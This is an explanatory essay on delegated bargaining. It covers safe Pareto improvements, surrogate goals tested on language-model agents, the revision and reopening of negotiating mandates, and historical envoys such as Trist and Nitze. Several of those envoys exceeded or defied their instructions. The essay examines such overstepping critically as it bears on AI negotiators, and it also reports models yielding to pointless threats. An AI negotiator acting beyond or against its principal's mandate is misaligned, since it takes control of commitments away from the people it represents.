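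Sauerberg and Oesterheld illustrate this with a version of Chicken in which the second player can also concede. Conceding gives the first player 8 and the second 0, whatever the first player does. The second player always gets more by swerving than by conceding, so nobody expects a concession. But conceding produces the largest total payoff, and the players can make use of it by agreeing in advance what to do for each pair of answers, then each writing "dare" or "swerve" on paper.

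| What the players choose | Original payoffs | New payoffs |
|---|---|---|
| Both dare | −9 and −9 | −2 and −2 |
| First dares, second swerves | 5 and 1 | 5 and 3 |
| First swerves, second dares | 1 and 5 | 3 and 5 |
| Both swerve | 3 and 3 | 4 and 4 |

If the first player writes "dare" on their paper and the second writes "swerve", the second actually concedes and the first hands over 3 of the 8. If both write "dare", they both actually dare only 5 times in 12 and both swerve the rest of the time, for an average payoff of −2. Each new payoff is half the old one plus 2.5, so both players have the same reasons to dare or swerve as before.

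The car sale offers no extra gains of this kind, because every sale already yields the full 3,000 dollars. If a rescaling leaves a player's payoffs of 2,400 and 600 unchanged, it must also leave zero unchanged.

The principals can instead change what their delegates care about. Oesterheld and Conitzer illustrate this with a demand game, in which two delegates who both insist on their demands enter a damaging conflict. The car negotiation has the same form when both delegates are bound. The principals agree that the car will sell for 18,500 dollars in that case, but tell the delegates to keep treating that result as worth nothing. If the delegates bargain exactly as before, each principal now gains 1,500 dollars in the 36 percent of talks that used to fail. Each side's expected gain rises from 960 to 1,500 dollars, and a seller who would have gained 2,400 dollars still does.

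The delegates must really ignore the rescue. If the seller's delegate takes it into account, the delegate will always bind itself, because doing so brings 2,400 instead of 1,500 against a flexible buyer and 1,500 instead of 600 against a bound one. Each principal therefore has a reason to secretly tell its own delegate that failure is harmless, and the other side needs some way to detect this. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (2025) studies improvements that rely on promises whose fulfilment the players can check afterwards, but a delegate's private aims may be hard to check even then.

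The principals also have to choose the rescue price. A sale at 19,000 would improve on a failed sale just as safely as one at 18,500, and the seller would prefer it. The principals could clash over this choice as they did over the car. One might even refuse any rescue, hoping the other side will yield for fear of losing the deal.

Sauerberg and Oesterheld suggest bringing in an outsider who buys a contract tied to the outcome. For the car, an investor could pay each principal 500 dollars in advance. If both delegates were bound, the principals would complete the sale anyway and give the investor the full 3,000 dollar gain. Each principal is 500 dollars better off in every case, so neither delegate has a reason to change course. With a 36 percent chance of such a clash, the investor pays 1,000 dollars for a claim worth 1,080 on average. But a sensible investor would worry that the principals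 had already agreed on a price and were selling a claim that would never pay.

### Programs that renegotiate

Delegates that are programs able to read each other can each carry a rule for renegotiating when their default positions would lead to a wasteful result. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2024) describes programs that first work out what their defaults would produce. If the result is wasteful and both programs have a suitable rule, they move to an outcome that is better for both. For example, if the seller's default is $19,400 and the buyer's is $17,600, there would be no sale, so two programs with the same rule could agree on $18,500 instead. Against a program with no such rule, the default applies.

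DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé define a safe Pareto improvement broadly, as any change to the players' programs that leaves everyone at least as well off whatever the original programs were. They show that, under fairly mild assumptions about what the players believe, each player does better by including renegotiation in its program. The result requires that the other side not treat a program worse because it is willing to renegotiate. A buyer who expects renegotiation to save the deal at 18,500 may violate this condition by setting a tougher default.

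They also argue that each player should be willing to renegotiate at least as far as the lowest payoff it could get in any efficient outcome, meaning one that nobody can improve on without hurting someone else. Both can then secure that payoff without agreeing on a particular improvement beforehand. If the car can sell only at 17,600, 18,500 or 19,400, this guarantees each side 600 dollars. If any price from 17,000 to 20,000 is possible, the lowest efficient payoff is zero, so neither side is guaranteed any gain.

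### Surrogate goals

A threat can do harm even when it fails. *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of Alice, who threatens to spend $100 on advertisements attacking Bob's business unless he leaves the local market. If Bob refuses and she carries out the threat, she loses the money and he loses customers.

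Bob could give his AI agent a surrogate goal, a harmless extra aim that draws threats away from what he cares about. He tells the agent to mind Alice burning 100 dollars exactly as much as it minds 100 dollars of hostile advertising. Alice can then threaten to burn the money instead of running the ads. She is no worse off, because this threat costs her the same and is equally likely to work, but Bob loses nothing if she carries it out. Nobody has to work out who would have won.

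Bob doesn't actually mind if Alice burns her money, so once she has threatened to do so, he would like his agent to refuse to give in, and Alice knows it. She will switch threats only if she trusts that the agent cares equally about both. Even then, she has no positive reason to switch. Bob could give her one by making the agent slightly less likely to yield to the original threat, but this changes how the agent treats people who have never heard of the surrogate goal. A rival who would gain customers from the advertisements would probably still prefer to run them.

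Oesterheld and colleagues tested whether language models could adopt such a goal, using 101 scenarios. In one, a fraudulent company threatens to spread damaging rumours unless a restaurant owner buys a listing in its directory. In the surrogate version, the company threatens to burn the same amount of its own money. They wanted the model to give in to both threats equally often.

A simple prompt that explained the surrogate goal worked poorly. Two other methods worked much better. One trained GPT-3.5 further on suitable answers. The other used three separate requests to a model, first to decide whether the message contained a surrogate threat, then to rewrite that threat as the ordinary one, and finally to respond to the rewritten message. The final request left out the surrogate threat, so the model couldn't dismiss it as harmless.

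The three-step method also had the fewest side effects. When money might burn but nobody was making a threat, it changed the models' behaviour by roughly 1 to 5 percentage points, compared with about 9 for the further-trained model and more than 10 for models with the simple prompt that had to answer without reasoning first.

The models tested, including GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, are now old. In early trials they often gave in to pointless threats as readily as to real ones, so the experimenters had to add instructions against this. Newer models may need less instruction. The scenarios allowed only two responses, giving in or refusing, and no live opponent chose which threat to make. The experiment therefore tests whether a model can treat the two threats alike, but not whether someone like Alice would believe that it does and burn her money instead.

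## What happens if instructions can be changed or a deal reopened?

A buyer who orders a delegate to pay at most 18,000 dollars for a car can usually change that order during the talks. Economists would call this renegotiating the delegate's contract. For an AI negotiator, it means revising the mandate, which the buyer can do without asking the seller. Reopening a deal, by contrast, changes terms that both sides have already agreed on, so it needs the other side's consent or a clause that both accepted.

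### Revising the mandate during the talks

Suppose the buyer, who values the car at 20,000 dollars, has shown the seller the delegate's limit of 18,000. The delegate, a human, earns 200 dollars if the sale goes through. The seller demands 19,000. If the limit stays, neither the buyer nor the delegate gains anything. If the buyer raises it to 19,000, the buyer gains 800 after paying the fee and the delegate gets 200. Both therefore prefer to raise the limit, and a seller who foresees this will ignore it and perhaps ask for 19,700.

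Any tough instruction works by making the delegate refuse an offer that the principal would rather accept. Once that offer arrives, both gain by changing the instruction. Gerratana and Koçkesen (2009), in *Strategic Effects of Incomplete and Renegotiation-Proof Contracts*, conclude that if the principal and delegate can renegotiate their contract without any friction, it has no effect on the other side. *Financial Contracts as Lasting Commitments* (2024) contrasts contracts with capital investment, since a firm can quickly cancel a manager's bonus but can't undo the construction of a factory.

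Dewatripont (1988), in *Commitment Through Renegotiation-Proof Contracts with Third Parties*, studied a firm that signs a contract with its workers to deter a competitor from entering the market. The firm and its workers can renegotiate after the competitor has seen the contract and decided whether to enter. The contract can still deter entry if one of the two parties has private information, but not if both know the same facts.

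The firm from the earlier example shows why. It earns 4 million dollars if it shares its market with a competitor and 1 million in a price war. The competitor gains 3 million if they share the market and loses 2 million in a price war. This time the firm has promised its workers to keep output high, which would cause a price war if the competitor entered. But once the competitor has entered, cutting output would cost the workers 1 million in wages and earn the firm 3 million more, so the firm can pay them 2 million to release it from the promise. The competitor expects this, so it enters.

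Now suppose sharing the market is worth 4 million to the firm one time in four and 2.2 million otherwise, and only the firm knows which. Release is then worth either 3 million or 1.2 million to the firm. If the workers ask for 1.2 million, they always get it, but they gain only 200,000 after losing their wages. If they ask for 3 million, they get it one time in four and gain 500,000 on average. So they ask for 3 million, and three times in four the firm refuses and the war goes ahead. The competitor would lose 750,000 on average by entering, so it stays out.

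An AI delegate doesn't offer this protection, because it doesn't ask for anything in return for a higher limit. To get it, the buyer would need to involve someone else.

Suppose a friend, for a small fee, promises the buyer 1,900 dollars if the purchase falls through. The buyer now prefers no deal to any price above 18,100. If the seller asks for 19,000, both the buyer and the friend would gain by changing the promise so that the friend pays the buyer 1,400 to go ahead. This saves the friend 500 and leaves the buyer 2,400 better off in all, instead of 1,900. But the buyer could make the same request if the seller had asked for only 18,000, a price the buyer would have accepted anyway. A friend who cannot see the seller's price and suspects this will refuse to change the promise.

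Gerratana and Koçkesen show that this kind of ignorance can preserve a commitment in take-it-or-leave-it bargaining, though not in every game. It fails if the buyer can prove what the seller demanded. AI negotiators usually keep a transcript, so the friend would have to be someone who won't accept transcripts as proof.

Publicly announcing the delegate's contract doesn't fully solve the problem, because the principal can still change it in secret. *Competing Vertical Structures* (Caillaud, Jullien and Picard, 1995) models two principals who announce contracts they can secretly change, and whose agents have private information. Whether the announcements influence the other side depends on whether the agents' choices are strategic complements or substitutes, and on whether each principal directly gains or loses from what the other side's agent does. A human agent at least has to consent to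 a new contract, and usually won't accept one that is worse than the old, whereas an AI delegate can't veto the change.

### How delay restores some commitment

Bester and Sákovics (2000), in *Delegated Bargaining and Renegotiation*, come closest to the car example. Their seller can bargain in person or send an intermediary, who can break off the talks to renegotiate the contract with the seller. Breaking off takes time, and this delay preserves part of the commitment. They find that delegation always brings some gain if the players are patient enough, which is surprising, since patient people mind delay the least.

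A simple version with the buyer as principal shows how delay helps. Suppose the buyer needs a week to raise the limit, each week of waiting costs the seller 200 dollars, and both expect to settle at 18,500 once the limit is gone. Holding out is then worth 18,300 to the seller today, so the seller will accept a limit slightly above 18,300 but hold out against one of 18,000. The week's delay saves the buyer almost 200 dollars.

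By the same calculation, a buyer who can rewrite a prompt in ten seconds saves almost nothing. The only real delay left is the time the buyer takes to notice a message and decide. A firm that lets a second AI system approve changes to the limit loses even that delay.

Bester and Sákovics also found that people gain less from delegating in markets where they can find other trading partners efficiently. AI agents can contact dozens of sellers at once, so this is another way they are likely to reduce the value of a tough delegate.

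### Making revision slow or costly

A buyer who wants the limit to hold can require a three-week wait before any increase takes effect. Waiting would then cost the seller 600 dollars and gain them only 500, so the seller accepts 18,000.

A waiting period on the buyer's own computer offers little protection, because the buyer can delete it along with the limit. A neutral company could instead hold the money and release no more than 18,000 before a fixed date. But the buyer and the company could agree to cancel that arrangement, and courts would probably let them, since courts don't typically interfere when both parties want to replace a contract (Dewatripont and Maskin, 1990, *Contract Renegotiation in Models of Asymmetric Information*). So the company needs its own reason to refuse. A company that sells this service to thousands of buyers has one, because nobody would pay for its limits once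 sellers learned that it lifts them on request.

Limits fixed in code also leave the user free to change them. AP2, the Agent Payments Protocol, lets a user sign a digital mandate that sets the conditions under which an AI agent may buy something. Others can detect any change to the mandate, and it can carry an expiry time. According to the payments company Eco, the specification recommends the shortest expiry that still lets the agent finish its task, and the parties who verify a purchase check it against every constraint. This protects the user from an agent that overspends, but it doesn't commit the user to those limits when dealing with a seller, because the user can sign a more generous mandate a minute later.

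In the strongest arrangement, a neutral company runs the price check and any increase takes effect only after a waiting period. The buyer can still deal with the seller directly. The waiting period can also hurt the buyer. If the buyer's alternative car sells to someone else on the first day, the buyer would really want to pay more for this one, but must wait three weeks or lose it too.

I would expect few private buyers to find this worthwhile.

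### Why parties reopen deals, and how this goes wrong

After a deal, the buyer no longer has to choose between staying flexible and looking tough. Both sides may want terms that can change, especially if the contract runs for years. *The Continent of International Law* (Koremenos 2009), a working paper on treaty design, reviews the usual reasons why contracts leave gaps. The parties can't foresee everything that might happen. Deciding what to do in each case takes effort, and describing the cases precisely enough for a court takes more.

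However, one side may use a power to reopen when the only relevant change is that the other side now depends on the deal. Suppose the buyer and seller agree on 18,500 for the car, with delivery in a month, and the buyer orders a 900-dollar wheelchair ramp that fits only this model. If the deal collapses, the buyer must pay 20,000 for the other car and another 900 for a new ramp, so the buyer would now pay up to 20,900 for this one. If the seller can reopen the price and they again settle halfway between their limits, the price rises to 18,950, and the seller gains 450 dollars, half the cost of the ramp.

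Economists call this the hold-up problem. A buyer who expects it will order the ramp only after delivery, even if ordering early would have saved 300 dollars, so neither of them gets that saving. If suing would cost the buyer more than 450 dollars, the seller may be able to reopen the deal by threatening to break the contract, even without a formal right to reopen it.

*Contracting with Third Parties* (Baliga and Sjöström) shows that, in standard models, bringing in an outsider can overcome hold-up. In practice, parties more often limit when they can reopen a deal and what they can change.

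### Reopeners in labour contracts

American labour contracts show how often parties use such powers. In *Early Contract Renegotiation*, Rich and Tracy (2011) examined private-sector contracts negotiated between 1970 and 1995, each covering at least a thousand workers. Of these, 4.2 percent had a scheduled reopener, a date on which union and employer would bargain again, but only over the size of a later wage increase. The two sides could also agree at any time to replace the whole contract. They did so in 7 percent of the 5,459 contracts with a complete history, on average seven months before the contract was due to end.

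Longer contracts gave them more reason to do this. The share was 3.9 percent for contracts of about two years, 8.4 percent for about three years, and 21.8 percent for about four years, though there were only 188 contracts in the last group.

Rich and Tracy then compared actual inflation with what a simple forecast would have predicted when each contract was signed. Inflation above the forecast reduces the real value of workers' wages, and inflation below it makes those wages more expensive for the employer. A typical surprise above the forecast raised the chance of an early renegotiation in a given quarter by about 20 percent, and one below it raised the chance by about 16 percent, a difference that could be due to chance. So these renegotiations don't look like one side exploiting the other. The effect is modest, since a 20 percent rise takes the average quarterly chance from 0.7 percent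 to a little over 0.8 percent.

Only large surprises had a measurable effect. Small ones had none, even when they added up over the life of a contract. This fits the predictions of *Contract Reopeners* (1995), in which the economist Leif Danziger modelled reopener clauses. One likely reason is that people put up with slightly wrong terms to avoid the nuisance of talks. AI negotiators make talks easier, so a firm that uses them can't rely on that nuisance to keep its suppliers from asking for changes every month, and has to write down how large a surprise must be to reopen the deal.

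### Expiry dates in treaties

Governments often choose the simpler method of letting an agreement run out and negotiating a new one. Barbara Koremenos studied a random sample of 234 international agreements and reports in *Duration ≠ Seriousness of Commitment* (2019) that most had a fixed duration. Her book, *The Continent of International Law*, puts the share at over 80 percent for economic agreements and just over half for environmental ones.

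Koremenos argues that an expiry date can make a promise more believable, because a government may keep a deal for five years that it would abandon if it were supposed to last forever. This seems to contradict the idea that limiting one's own options makes a promise believable. Her main example is the International Coffee Agreement of 1962, which gave each exporting country a quota. Brazil and Colombia wanted to keep their large shares fixed, while African countries, whose production was growing fast, wanted shares that could change. A limited term let both groups sign. They changed the quotas in 1968, 1976 and 1983, and Brazil's share fell from 39.2 to 30.8 percent between the first agreement and the last.

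If Koremenos is right, fixed terms should be more common where the future is harder to predict, and her data support this. To reduce bias, one group of coders judged how uncertain each agreement's consequences were, and a separate group recorded its clauses. In *Contracting around International Uncertainty* (2005), she also found that governments use fixed terms more when they dislike risk and less when the terms are burdensome. The data can't show whether the coffee agreement would have collapsed without an expiry date, but the bargaining over quotas makes it plausible.

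Renegotiating helps only if the parties have learned something. In *Loosening the Ties that Bind* (2001), Koremenos uses an earlier model to show that it helps less when results vary for reasons unrelated to the agreement. For example, a firm that has had one bad quarter with a supplier may not know whether the contract or the weather was to blame. Koremenos's case study is the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, whose members had to decide after 25 years whether to extend it. They made it permanent in 1995.

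An expiry date also limits hold-up, because neither side has a right to new terms before then. But it protects only investments that pay off within the term. A supplier that buys a machine with a ten-year life to serve a two-year contract will be in a weak position when the contract ends. Cheap AI negotiators make short contracts more attractive by lowering the cost of negotiating the next one, but they don't protect that supplier's investment.

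### What to tell the delegate about reopening

Suppose a firm's AI negotiator has bought cardboard boxes for three years at 1 dollar each, and paper makes up 40 percent of the supplier's costs. The firm could give it these instructions, provided the contract contains a matching clause:

| Question | Instruction |
|---|---|
| Who may reopen? | Either side may, but on our side only the purchasing manager |
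| On what trigger? | A published index of paper prices moves by more than 20 percent within a quarter |
| Within what bounds? | Only the price per box, at most once a year, and by no more than 40 percent of the change in the index |
| May the delegate answer a request? | It may check the index and settle any change of up to 10 cents that the clause allows. It sends every other request to the manager and agrees to nothing |

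If the price of paper rises by 25 percent, the price of a box can rise by at most 10 cents, so the delegate can handle that request alone. Neither side controls the price of paper, and the rise is a large, sudden change like the ones that led unions and employers to renegotiate. Without the limit, a supplier with a valid reason to reopen the price might also use the occasion to ask for faster payment and a longer contract.

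Principals are most likely to forget the last row. A human buyer who has closed a deal moves on to other work and may take a week to answer an email. An AI negotiator that still has access to its inbox will answer at once, and the supplier's own agent can easily try a new argument every day until one succeeds. If the mandate doesn't mention reopening, the delegate may treat its old power to agree on a price as still in force, so the firm should state that this power ends when the contract is signed.

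The car's owner, who already allows a small discount if an inspection finds a fault, needs to add only one sentence: "Send me any other request to change the price, and don't agree to it yourself."

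## How much authority have governments given their negotiators?

Before fast communication, governments had to decide in advance what an envoy could settle alone, because an envoy in a distant capital might wait months for a reply. Giving him more authority made it less likely that a ruler would lose a deal, but more likely that the envoy would agree to a bad one.

### Messengers and procurators

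A medieval ruler could send a nuncius, a messenger whose words had the same legal force as a letter. Queller (1967), in *The Office of Ambassador in the Middle Ages*, quotes the jurist Azo, who likened the nuncius to a magpie because he only repeated his master's words. A nuncius was more useful than a letter because he could answer questions and robbers couldn't read his message. But he could commit his ruler only to terms the ruler had already accepted. Henry III of England sent nuncii to conclude his marriage treaty with the Count of Provence after the royal council had agreed to the conditions.

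In the late twelfth century, rulers began sending procurators as well, an idea they took from Roman private law. A procurator carried a document called full powers, in which the ruler promised in advance to stand by whatever the procurator agreed to. Rulers did this because unexpected matters could need a quick decision when nobody could easily consult the king, according to an English document of 1235 that Queller quotes.

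These powers could be very wide. In 1201 the leaders of the Fourth Crusade sent Geoffrey of Villehardouin and several other envoys to arrange ships. The envoys chose Venice themselves, agreed to terms the leaders had not foreseen and borrowed money to start the work before reporting back. They ordered transport for 33,500 men, but only about a third of that number turned up, so the crusaders couldn't pay. The debt helped turn the crusade against Christian cities, including Constantinople.

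Rulers gave their envoys less discretion as messengers began to travel more often. By the fifteenth century, Venice commonly sent envoys without full powers and gave them the power to sign only after reading the draft they had negotiated.

Queller found that full powers were enough to bind a ruler. When Duke Leopold of Austria tried to back out of an agreement his envoys had made with Venice in 1406, the Venetians replied that the envoys had already committed him. Rulers often ratified such treaties anyway, mostly for the publicity and ceremony. According to J. Mervyn Jones, whose work Queller cites, governments became free to refuse ratification only after the American and French revolutions.

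### Papers to show and papers to hide

Envoys increasingly carried written instructions too. The other side read an envoy's full powers to find out what he could sign, but his instructions were between him and his ruler. François de Callières, a French diplomat who published a well-known handbook on negotiation in 1716, described these instructions as a general guide that the envoy should normally keep secret.

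A government could therefore show the other side wide powers while privately imposing narrow limits. It could also prepare its envoys for different demands. English envoys sent to make peace with the Scots in 1342 carried one document that let them bind the king and another that required his later approval. Queller thinks governments issued such pairs because the other side sometimes wanted the king's personal ratification, not because the king wanted to restrain his envoys.

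### Told to follow French advice

In June 1781 Congress sent new instructions to the five men it had chosen to make peace with Britain. *Instructions to the Joint Commission to Negotiate a Peace Treaty*, by Congress's president, Samuel Huntington, set only two fixed terms. Britain had to accept the independence of the thirteen states, and the American treaties with France had to stay in force. Congress thought it unsafe to bind such distant envoys on anything else, so Huntington referred them to earlier instructions for its wishes on boundaries. If Britain would not formally recognise independence, the envoys could agree to a truce, as long as Britain kept no part of the thirteen states.

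But Huntington also ordered the envoys to do nothing without the knowledge and agreement of the French government, and ultimately to follow its advice. France was America's main ally, but it had its own war aims. The French minister in Philadelphia, La Luzerne, had taken just over two weeks to persuade Congress to give up its earlier demands, according to the Massachusetts Historical Society's *Papers of John Adams, volume 11*. Congress added the order to follow French advice after a conference with him, so France had helped to write the mandate.

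One of the envoys, John Adams, doesn't seem to have read the order for more than a year. The letter containing it arrived in cipher, and he decoded only parts of it. He later wrote that he first saw this passage when he reached Paris in 1782. DocsTeach's *Report of the Committee Regarding Instructions to Peace Commissioners* quotes him as fearing that Congress had surrendered its sovereignty to a French minister.

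The envoys negotiated without French approval and signed preliminary articles with Britain on 30 November 1782. They kept to the two fixed terms. In *The American Peace Commissioners to Robert R. Livingston*, Adams, Franklin and Jay told Congress that the articles would go into a final treaty only when France and Britain had also agreed. They also obtained a western border on the Mississippi, although French diplomats had favoured one further east. Congress had once called the Mississippi border essential, but stopped insisting on it under La Luzerne's influence. The envoys' report, dated 14 December, reached Philadelphia on 12 March 1783, and Congress ratified the articles a month later.

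### A detailed mandate that nobody expected to outgrow

In March 1803 James Madison, the American secretary of state, wrote one of the most thorough mandates on record. In *Letter from James Madison to Robert R. Livingston and James Monroe*, he told the two envoys to buy New Orleans and the Floridas from France. His enclosed draft treaty offered 30 million livres, but he allowed them to go to 50 million "rather than lose the main object". At the exchange rate in his draft, those sums were 5.5 million and 9.2 million dollars.

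Madison also told them how to price part of the territory if France wouldn't sell all of it. He valued the two Floridas together at a quarter as much as New Orleans, and East Florida at half as much as West Florida. At the maximum price of 50 million livres for the whole, New Orleans was worth 40 million, West Florida about 6.7 million and East Florida about 3.3 million. If the envoys couldn't get East Florida, they knew to lower their maximum by roughly 3.3 million.

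If France refused to sell all of New Orleans, the envoys were to work down this list:

- as large a part of it as they could get
- enough land on the river for a large trading town, as near the mouth as possible
- a better version of the existing right to store goods there, with permission to own property, build hospitals and keep consuls

The letter has similar steps for lesser matters. The negotiators could give France equal trading rights in the ceded ports for ten years, or longer if France insisted. If the deal depended on it, they could also give France equal trading rights on the Mississippi with no time limit.

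None of this covered France's offer to sell all of Louisiana, including the territory west of the Mississippi. The envoys agreed within three weeks of Monroe's arrival, according to the Lehrman Institute, and signed a treaty dated 30 April. The purchase roughly doubled the size of the country. It cost 15 million dollars, including debts that France owed to American citizens, and exceeded Madison's limit by over 60 percent.

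Madison approved, though he admitted in his letter of 29 July, *To Robert R. Livingston and James Monroe*, that the envoys' powers did not cover the western land. He explained that even the most hopeful people in Washington had wanted only a border on the river, and that asking for more might have looked greedy. He was less happy about the money. He had authorised 2 million dollars in early cash to lower the price or speed up the handover, and the envoys had not used it for either purpose.

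The treaty took eleven weeks to reach Washington. If the envoys had asked for approval first, they would have lost about five months, and Britain and France were at war again by May. The treaty still needed ratification in Washington, so signing it secured the offer and left their government free to reject it.

### Following a mandate after the principal has withdrawn it

President James Polk sent Nicholas Trist to negotiate peace with Mexico in April 1847. That autumn Polk recalled him because he wanted the talks held in Washington, but the order took six weeks to arrive, according to the National Constitution Center's *The man who delivered California to the U.S.* By then Trist believed he had only a short time to reach a deal with an unstable Mexican government. He stayed, and sent Polk a 65-page letter explaining why. On 2 February 1848 he signed a treaty in which Mexico gave up about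 half its territory, including California, for 15 million dollars.

The Council on Foreign Relations' *Remembering the 1848 Treaty of Guadalupe Hidalgo* points out that Trist had obtained everything in his original instructions. But the American army had since captured Mexico City, and Polk now wanted more land. In Liu's test of AI negotiators, a delegate fails if it keeps bargaining to its old limit after its principal has tightened it, and Trist did much the same thing.

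Polk was furious but sent the treaty to the Senate, which approved it in March. He told his cabinet that the border matched the instructions of the previous April, and opposition to the war was growing. He would have struggled to explain rejecting his own terms. Trist lost his post, and by 1860 he was a paymaster for a railway company in Philadelphia, according to the Homestead Museum's *Portrait Gallery/On This Day* (2018).

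### What the telegraph changed

In *Under the Wire*, the historian David Paull Nickles found that the telegraph helped foreign ministries to centralise but did not always take away their envoys' autonomy, according to Publishers Weekly's review. He was testing the familiar account that ambassadors made policy until the telegraph reduced them to following instructions from home. His cases were the War of 1812, a crisis between Britain and the United States in 1861, and the Zimmermann telegram of 1917. Telegrams were expensive, often arrived garbled, and could be intercepted by spies.

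Nickles also argues that speed made disputes more dangerous, because statesmen made decisions while they were still angry and the public was urging them on. In 1861 an American warship seized two Confederate envoys from a British ship. No Atlantic cable was working, so messages took around two weeks to cross, and both governments had time to calm down before the Americans released the men. Slow news could do harm too. In 1812 the United States declared war before learning that Britain had announced, only days earlier, that it would suspend the trade restrictions at the centre of the quarrel.

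Medieval Venice already gave its envoys little discretion four centuries before the telegraph, which also complicates the familiar account. In the twentieth century, fast communication did not guarantee that negotiators would follow their instructions.

### Full powers in public, referral in private

In October 1921 five Irish delegates went to London to negotiate with the British government. Their credentials gave them power to "negotiate and conclude" a treaty. On the same day, the Irish leader Éamon de Valera gave them a second document, *Instructions to plenipotentiaries from the Cabinet* (de Valera, 1921). It confirmed their full powers but required them to notify Dublin before deciding any main question and wait for a reply. They also had to send Dublin the complete text of the treaty before signing it, and wait again.

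On the night of 5 December, the British prime minister, David Lloyd George, demanded that the Irish delegates sign at once or face war. They could have telephoned Dublin, but signed in the early hours without sending the final text there. The Irish parliament, the Dáil, approved the treaty by 64 votes to 57 after a bitter debate in which members disputed what powers the delegates had held, according to Google Arts & Culture. The split over the treaty led to civil war the following summer.

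In that dispute, defenders of the delegates could cite the first line of de Valera's instructions, which granted full powers, and critics could cite the third, which took much of that power back. De Valera did not explain which line should prevail in an emergency.

The duty to refer back was also weaker because it was secret, which left each delegate to resist the pressure personally. If the credentials had required Dublin's approval of the text, the delegates could have replied that they had no power to sign that night. Lloyd George might still have made the same threat, but he would have had to either give them time to send the text home or break off talks over his refusal to do so.

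### Exploring a deal without signing one

Paul Nitze led the American side in talks with the Soviet Union about medium-range nuclear missiles in Europe. President Reagan's position was the "zero option", under which the United States would cancel its planned missiles if the Soviets dismantled all of theirs. Reagan had also authorised Nitze to explore any chance of significant movement, according to *A Walk in the Woods, 1981–1984*, a chapter of a biography of Nitze.

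In July 1982 Nitze went for a walk outside Geneva with his Soviet counterpart, Yuli Kvitsinsky, and showed him four papers that nobody in the White House or State Department had cleared. They outlined a compromise in which the Soviets would sharply reduce their SS-20 missiles, and the Americans would deploy cruise missiles but not the faster Pershing II ballistic missile.

Neither government accepted the deal. Richard Boverie, a White House official, wrote that Nitze had "gone far beyond his instructions" and warned that he might encourage others to do the same and might have undermined the zero option. Even an unofficial proposal showed Moscow that the American negotiator thought his own government's position was unrealistic.

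Nitze kept his job. By March 1983 Reagan also wanted to offer an interim deal short of zero, and Nitze's general approach became official policy. That may not vindicate him, because in 1987 the two countries signed a treaty that abolished these missiles entirely, and he had assumed in his papers that the Soviets would never agree to that.

### The European Union's negotiating directives

The European Union has a standing procedure for giving its negotiators a mandate. Article 218 of the *Consolidated version of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union* gives the main decisions to the Council, which represents the member governments. The Council authorises talks, adopts written negotiating directives, authorises the signing of the agreement and concludes it. The European Commission, the EU's executive, usually negotiates.

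The Council can also appoint a special committee that the Commission must consult during the talks. After the Council adopted directives for linking the EU's carbon market with Australia's, the two institutions went to court over how far this control extends. In *European Commission v Council of the European Union* (2015), the Court of Justice accepted that the Council could require regular reports. But it ruled that neither the Council nor the committee could impose detailed negotiating positions on the Commission during the talks.

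The Council decides case by case whether to publish its directives.

| Talks | Directives adopted | Directives published |
|---|---|---|
| United States (TTIP, a trade and investment deal) | June 2013 | October 2014 |
| Japan | 2012 | September 2017, after agreement in principle |
| Chile | November 2017 | January 2018 |

The TTIP directives had leaked online in June 2013, so they were hardly secret when the Council published them. It did so after the EU's ombudsman, Emily O'Reilly, opened an inquiry, according to the European Ombudsman's *Ombudsman welcomes Council decision to publish TTIP negotiating directives* (2014). Agence Europe's *TTIP* (2014) reported that Italy, which then held the Council's presidency, argued that openness would strengthen the case for a deal. The Chilean directives were the first complete mandate the Council published for an agreement on both politics and trade,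 according to WiredGov's *EU-Chile association agreement* (2018).

Publishing its negotiating instructions weakens the EU's position less than publishing Madison's would have weakened his. Madison's letter set a limit of 50 million livres, so a French official who read it would have known exactly how much to ask for. The TTIP directives are 17 pages of mostly general aims and contain no comparable limit.

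A published exclusion can even help, because it works like a visible commitment. At France's insistence, the TTIP directives kept film and television out of the talks, so American negotiators could see that the Commission had no authority to give way on them. But a narrow scope rules out trades. In 2019, despite French opposition, the Council approved two mandates for talks with the United States, covering industrial goods and product testing. The mandates left out farm products, which the Americans wanted to include, so the Commission could not offer better access for American food in return for lower tariffs on European cars.

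### Narrow and wide mandates

The five named envoys or delegations departed from different kinds of instruction, and some could have asked for permission far more easily than others.

| Case | Time to get word home | What they departed from | How the government could still refuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peace with Britain, 1782 | Three months | Duty to follow French advice | Ratification by Congress |
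| Louisiana, 1803 | Eleven weeks | Land and price | Ratification |
| Peace with Mexico, 1848 | Several weeks | Order to come home | Ratification |
| Anglo-Irish Treaty, 1921 | Minutes by telephone | Duty to send the text to Dublin | Vote in the Dáil |
| Missile talks, 1982 | Minutes by telephone | The zero option | Nothing signed |

These cases are poor evidence for how often disobedience succeeds. Historians write more about envoys who broke their instructions and changed a border than about the thousands who followed orders and brought home an ordinary treaty, or who disobeyed and were disowned. In 1809, for example, David Erskine, the British minister in Washington, agreed to lift trade restrictions without securing the conditions his government had set. American ships sailed for British ports, but the government rejected the agreement and recalled him, and relations ended up worse than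 before.

The cases give better evidence about how to write a mandate. Wide discretion did less harm when the government could still refuse the result, as all five governments could. The crusaders of 1201 could not refuse in practice, because their envoys had already committed them to the ships. But the right to refuse is hard to use once an envoy has signed. A government that rejects the text may face a threat of war, like Lloyd George's, or have to explain to voters why it no longer accepts the terms it set the previous April.

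Narrow instructions worked badly when they controlled the wrong thing. Congress let its envoys decide what border to accept but required them to follow the advice of an ally whose preferred border differed from its own. A firm buying through a marketplace makes the same mistake if it tells its AI negotiator to follow the marketplace's pricing tool when the marketplace earns more from higher prices. Madison's mandate was more useful because he explained what each piece of territory was worth and what to try next, so the envoys could adapt without guessing at his priorities.

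The case for giving negotiators discretion is weaker when communication is fast. Livingston and Monroe had to either sign or lose months waiting for an answer, whereas an AI negotiator can usually ask its principal. If the offer will expire before the principal answers, the AI can accept subject to approval, as the two envoys did, provided the other side understands that the deal is not yet binding.

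Where this history depends on the envoy's personal risk, it is harder to apply to AI negotiators. Trist risked his career by staying in Mexico, which gave him a strong reason to be sure of his judgement. An AI negotiator has no career to lose, so it lacks that check if it is allowed to break its instructions "when clearly justified".

Human envoys also knew things that nobody had written down. Madison told Livingston and Monroe that the president was relying on "your information, your judgment, and your fidelity". Madison later explained that he had put less in the letter because Monroe knew the government's thinking well. An AI negotiator given only the letter would have the valuation of New Orleans at four times the Floridas, but no information about whether the president wanted the land west of the Mississippi.

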